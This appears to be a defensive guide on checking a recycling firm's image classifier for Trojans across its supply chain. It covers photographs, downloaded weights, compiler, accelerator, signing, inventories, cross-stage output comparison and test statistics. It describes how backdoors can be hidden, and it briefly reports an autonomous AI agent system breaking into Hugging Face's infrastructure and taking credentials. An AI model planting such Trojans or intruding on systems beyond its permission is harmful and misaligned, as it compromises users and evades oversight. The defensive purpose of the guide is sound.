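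The firm downloaded a general image classifier that a university group had published on a public model hub. It gave the model a new last layer, fine-tuned it on 60,000 labelled photographs from a data vendor and compiled it with open-source software. A small chip company then installed the compiled model on its own accelerator.

### The components and who could alter them

| Component | Supplier | Who could alter it | Families this opens |
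|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | University group, through the hub | The group, its data and software suppliers, the hub's staff, an intruder at the hub | Data-driven, model-based, library-based, neuron-level |
| Photographs | Data vendor | The vendor, its photographers and labellers | Data-driven |
| Training framework | Open-source project | Its developers, the site that hosts the packages | Library-based |
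| Fine-tuned model file | The firm | Employees, an intruder, the chip company | Neuron-level |
| Compiler | Open-source project | Its developers, the site that hosts the packages | Library-based |
| Drivers and firmware | Chip company | Its programmers, anyone who controls its updates | Library-based |
| Accelerator | Chip company | Its designers, vendors of circuit blocks, the factory | Hardware-based |
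| Memory in the running device | The firm | Other programs on the device | Neuron-level |

Downloading the model exposes the firm to four families of attack because it inherits every exposure the university had. The hub is a realistic target. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, starting with a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine. The system obtained several of the company's credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved.

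### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Exposure that disappears | Exposure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The firm trains from scratch | Trojans in the downloaded weights | Photographs, training software, compiler, chip, and the network's design if the firm copied it |
| The firm takes and labels its own photographs | The data vendor | Everything in the downloaded model, software and chip |
| The firm runs the model without compiling it | A malicious compiler, and Trojans that compilation activates | Weights, training software, chip |
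| The firm uses an ordinary graphics card | The chip company's access to the model | Weights, software, memory faults, and circuits that need no knowledge of the model |

Training from scratch protects the firm less than it may expect. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues describe a case in which a customer trains a clean model and a malicious hardware supplier edits it before installation. The customer trusts its own model, so nobody inspects it again.

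The graphics card helps because its maker never handles the firm's model and cannot tailor a circuit to it. However, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues did not study general-purpose chips, so their results do not show that these are safe.

If the firm takes its own photographs, an outsider can still put marked items on the belt. The firm's staff would label them correctly, so the attacker would need a clean-label method.

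### Provenance, signatures and inventories

The firm should start with the easy checks, since there is no point in scanning a file from the wrong source. It should first find out who made each component and whether they signed it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The publisher's software calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of every file in the model, including settings as well as weights, then lists the hashes in one document and signs it. The firm checks that the signature is the university's, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

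A valid signature rules out tampering at the hub, but not a Trojan that was in the model before the university signed it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, states that signing does not guarantee robustness. Because an insider could alter a model between training and publication, it recommends signing at both points. Fine-tuning or quantising a model creates a new one that needs its own signature. The firm should therefore sign its fine-tuned model and, by the same reasoning, the compiled program.

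CoSAI advises users to verify a model's signature right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Sharif notes in a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force that signatures on stored model files do not cover the origin of the training data or the model's outputs.

An inventory can fill some of these gaps. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI. They supplement the entries for ordinary software, which a group of national agencies updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The recycling firm could use the AI entries as follows:

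- **Photographs:** the dataset's hash, its origin, and how the vendor collected and labelled it.
- **Downloaded model:** its hash, its producer and the earlier models it came from.
- **Software:** the frameworks, libraries, firmware and other tools that the system needs.
- **Accelerator:** a link to a separate hardware inventory, if one exists.

The hardware entry is the weakest, because a small chip company may have no such inventory. The whole list is voluntary, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an inventory alone is not enough to improve security. Suppliers can declare only what they know, so a vendor who has not noticed poisoned photographs will not list them.

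Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from seven other countries publish broader advice, last updated in March 2026. ASD's ACSC (2025) covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and recommends keeping a register of approved model versions. Its hardware advice includes signed drivers and firmware, which protect against tampered software but would not reveal a malicious circuit. The guidance also suggests fine-tuning or pruning a model to weaken hidden changes, but the firm should not rely on these methods because many Trojans have survived both.

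### The file, its graph and its weights

Next, the firm checks that the downloaded file's hash matches the published one. A valid signature makes this check unnecessary, but many models are unsigned. For an unsigned model, the firm should get the hash from the university's own website, because an intruder who replaces a file on the hub could also replace the hash beside it. ASD's ACSC cautions that a match shows only that the file is the one the source published, not that it was unaltered before publication.

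Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the file will no longer match the published hash. The firm has to record a new hash for its own file and another for the compiled program. It cannot easily continue this check on the accelerator. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to verify the weights on a finished device.

The third check is to compare the model's computational graph with the published design. The firm should ask for an explanation of any path or operation that is not in the design. It should inspect the version that goes into the compiler, because converting a model to another format can change its graph.

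Fourth, the firm should run model-level detection on the fine-tuned model, since the downloaded one may not have had a "cardboard" label for trigger inversion to test. A low suspicion score does not show that the model is clean, because detectors often fail on kinds of models they were not developed for. If the scan produces possible triggers, the firm should save them for the next check.

### The same inputs at three stages

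Finally, the firm runs the same photographs through the uncompiled model in its training framework, the compiled program, and the device. It should resize and scale the photographs once and save the results so that all three runs receive identical inputs.

For the middle run, the firm needs a way to execute the compiled program without the accelerator, such as a trusted simulator. It could compile the model for an ordinary processor instead, but that would produce a different program, so agreement between the runs would be weaker evidence about the program on the device.

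If M(x) is the original model's list of scores for an input x and C(x) is the compiled model's, Chen, Peng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agreement:

- **Semantic equivalence:** M(x) = C(x) for every possible input.
- **Decision equivalence:** the highest-scoring label is the same for every possible input.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** the highest-scoring label is the same for every input tested.

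The firm can establish only the third. Ordinary compilers already fail the first because of rounding, and nobody can test every possible photograph.

Suppose one photograph shows a battery. The pattern of answers suggests where to look:

| Framework | Compiled program | Device | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Battery | Battery | This photograph reveals nothing |
| Battery | Cardboard | Cardboard | The compiler, or a model prepared to change when compiled |
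| Battery | Battery | Cardboard | The chip, its drivers and firmware, its memory, or the installed copy of the model |
| Cardboard | Cardboard | Cardboard | The weights or graph, or an ordinary mistake |

The firm can narrow the location further by replacing one component at a time. If the model's answer changes at compilation, the firm can build the same version of the compiler from source code it has reviewed and compile the model again. If the answers before and after compilation now match, the old copy of the compiler is the likely cause, but if they still differ, the model itself is more suspect.

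If the answer changes only on the device, the firm should save the memory contents before reloading the model. Reloading should remove a flipped bit. If the disagreement continues, the firm can install a separately trained model and test it on the same photograph. A Trojan split between model and chip should then stop working.

As the last row shows, the method's main limit is that it misses Trojans introduced through poisoned photographs, because the model gives the same wrong answer at every stage. To look for one, the firm needs to compare the model with another trained on different data. ASD's ACSC suggests training several models on different datasets and comparing them, but adds that the cost may be too high for low-risk systems.

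### Rounding differences and natural weaknesses

The original and compiled models can give different labels without an attack, because compilation can change rounding. For example, if the original model scores "battery" at 5.2000004 and "cardboard" at 5.2000001, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. If compilation changes each score by at most e, it can reverse the order of two labels only when their original scores are no more than 2e apart.

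The firm should therefore record scores as well as labels. It can measure the usual value of e by running a trusted model through the same stages. If e is 0.000001, rounding can reverse the order of two scores only if they are within 0.000002 of each other. An accelerator that uses 8-bit weights will have a larger e, perhaps 0.05, so it could reverse scores up to 0.1 apart. Neither value could explain a "cardboard" score jumping from 2 to 16 and overtaking a "battery" score of 9.

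A Trojan activated by compilation also starts with a rounding difference, which later layers amplify. Even if the firm can trace a change in the final scores to rounding, it should judge the size of that change.

The same wrong answer at all three stages may result from a natural weakness. If most of the vendor's cardboard photographs had a brown background, the classifier might label a battery on a brown tray as "cardboard", an accidental shortcut like those that Reese and colleagues found. The firm can photograph batteries on trays of several colours and check whether brown backgrounds are common in the cardboard training photographs. These checks may explain the error without showing whether someone arranged the photographs that way. The firm needs to correct the error either way, since an attacker could also use brown trays.

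### What 10,000 matching answers show

Suppose the firm tests 10,000 photographs and finds no disagreement beyond what rounding can explain. If the true rate of disagreement is p and the photographs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

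The limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of inputs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a medical paper on the same problem, gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 10,000 inputs is about 0.046%.

If the belt carries 200,000 items a day, a limit of 0.03% still allows up to 60 disagreements a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the firm would need about 600,000 matching photographs.

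The inputs must also be independent. If the 10,000 pictures are video frames of 500 items, with 20 similar frames of each, the firm has closer to 500 independent inputs. The limit is then about 3/500, or 0.6%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the test. If the firm took its photographs at one site in June, the result applies to items like those, not to a battery that an attacker marks in July. Even if one item in a million already carried the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including one. Once the attacker starts adding the mark on purpose, that earlier frequency no longer predicts how often the trigger will appear.

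More clean photographs therefore do little to rule out a Trojan. The firm can add possible triggers from its model scan, unusual marks and photographs from other sites to its tests, and should report those results separately. It can also compare the stages on live inputs if it has the computing capacity.

### Safe file formats and clean model scans

ASD's ACSC recommends file formats that cannot run code when opened. These formats protect the firm's computers, but the weights in a safe file can still contain a Trojan. Similarly, a 2024 flaw let malicious chat templates run arbitrary code in one popular language-model program. Fogel and colleagues point out that fixing this flaw does not stop their template Trojan, which uses only normal template functions.

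The software that loads a model can also have flaws. Mascellino (2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*) reports three such flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The firm should first open a download on an isolated computer, even if the weights are in a safe format.

Another common mistake is to assume that a scan of the model also covers the device. A Trojan split between the model and the chip works only on the altered accelerator. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues therefore distinguish testing the model from testing the complete system, even when both tests use only inputs and outputs. The firm should repeat its input-output tests on the installed device, and again after the chip company updates the firmware or replaces the accelerator.
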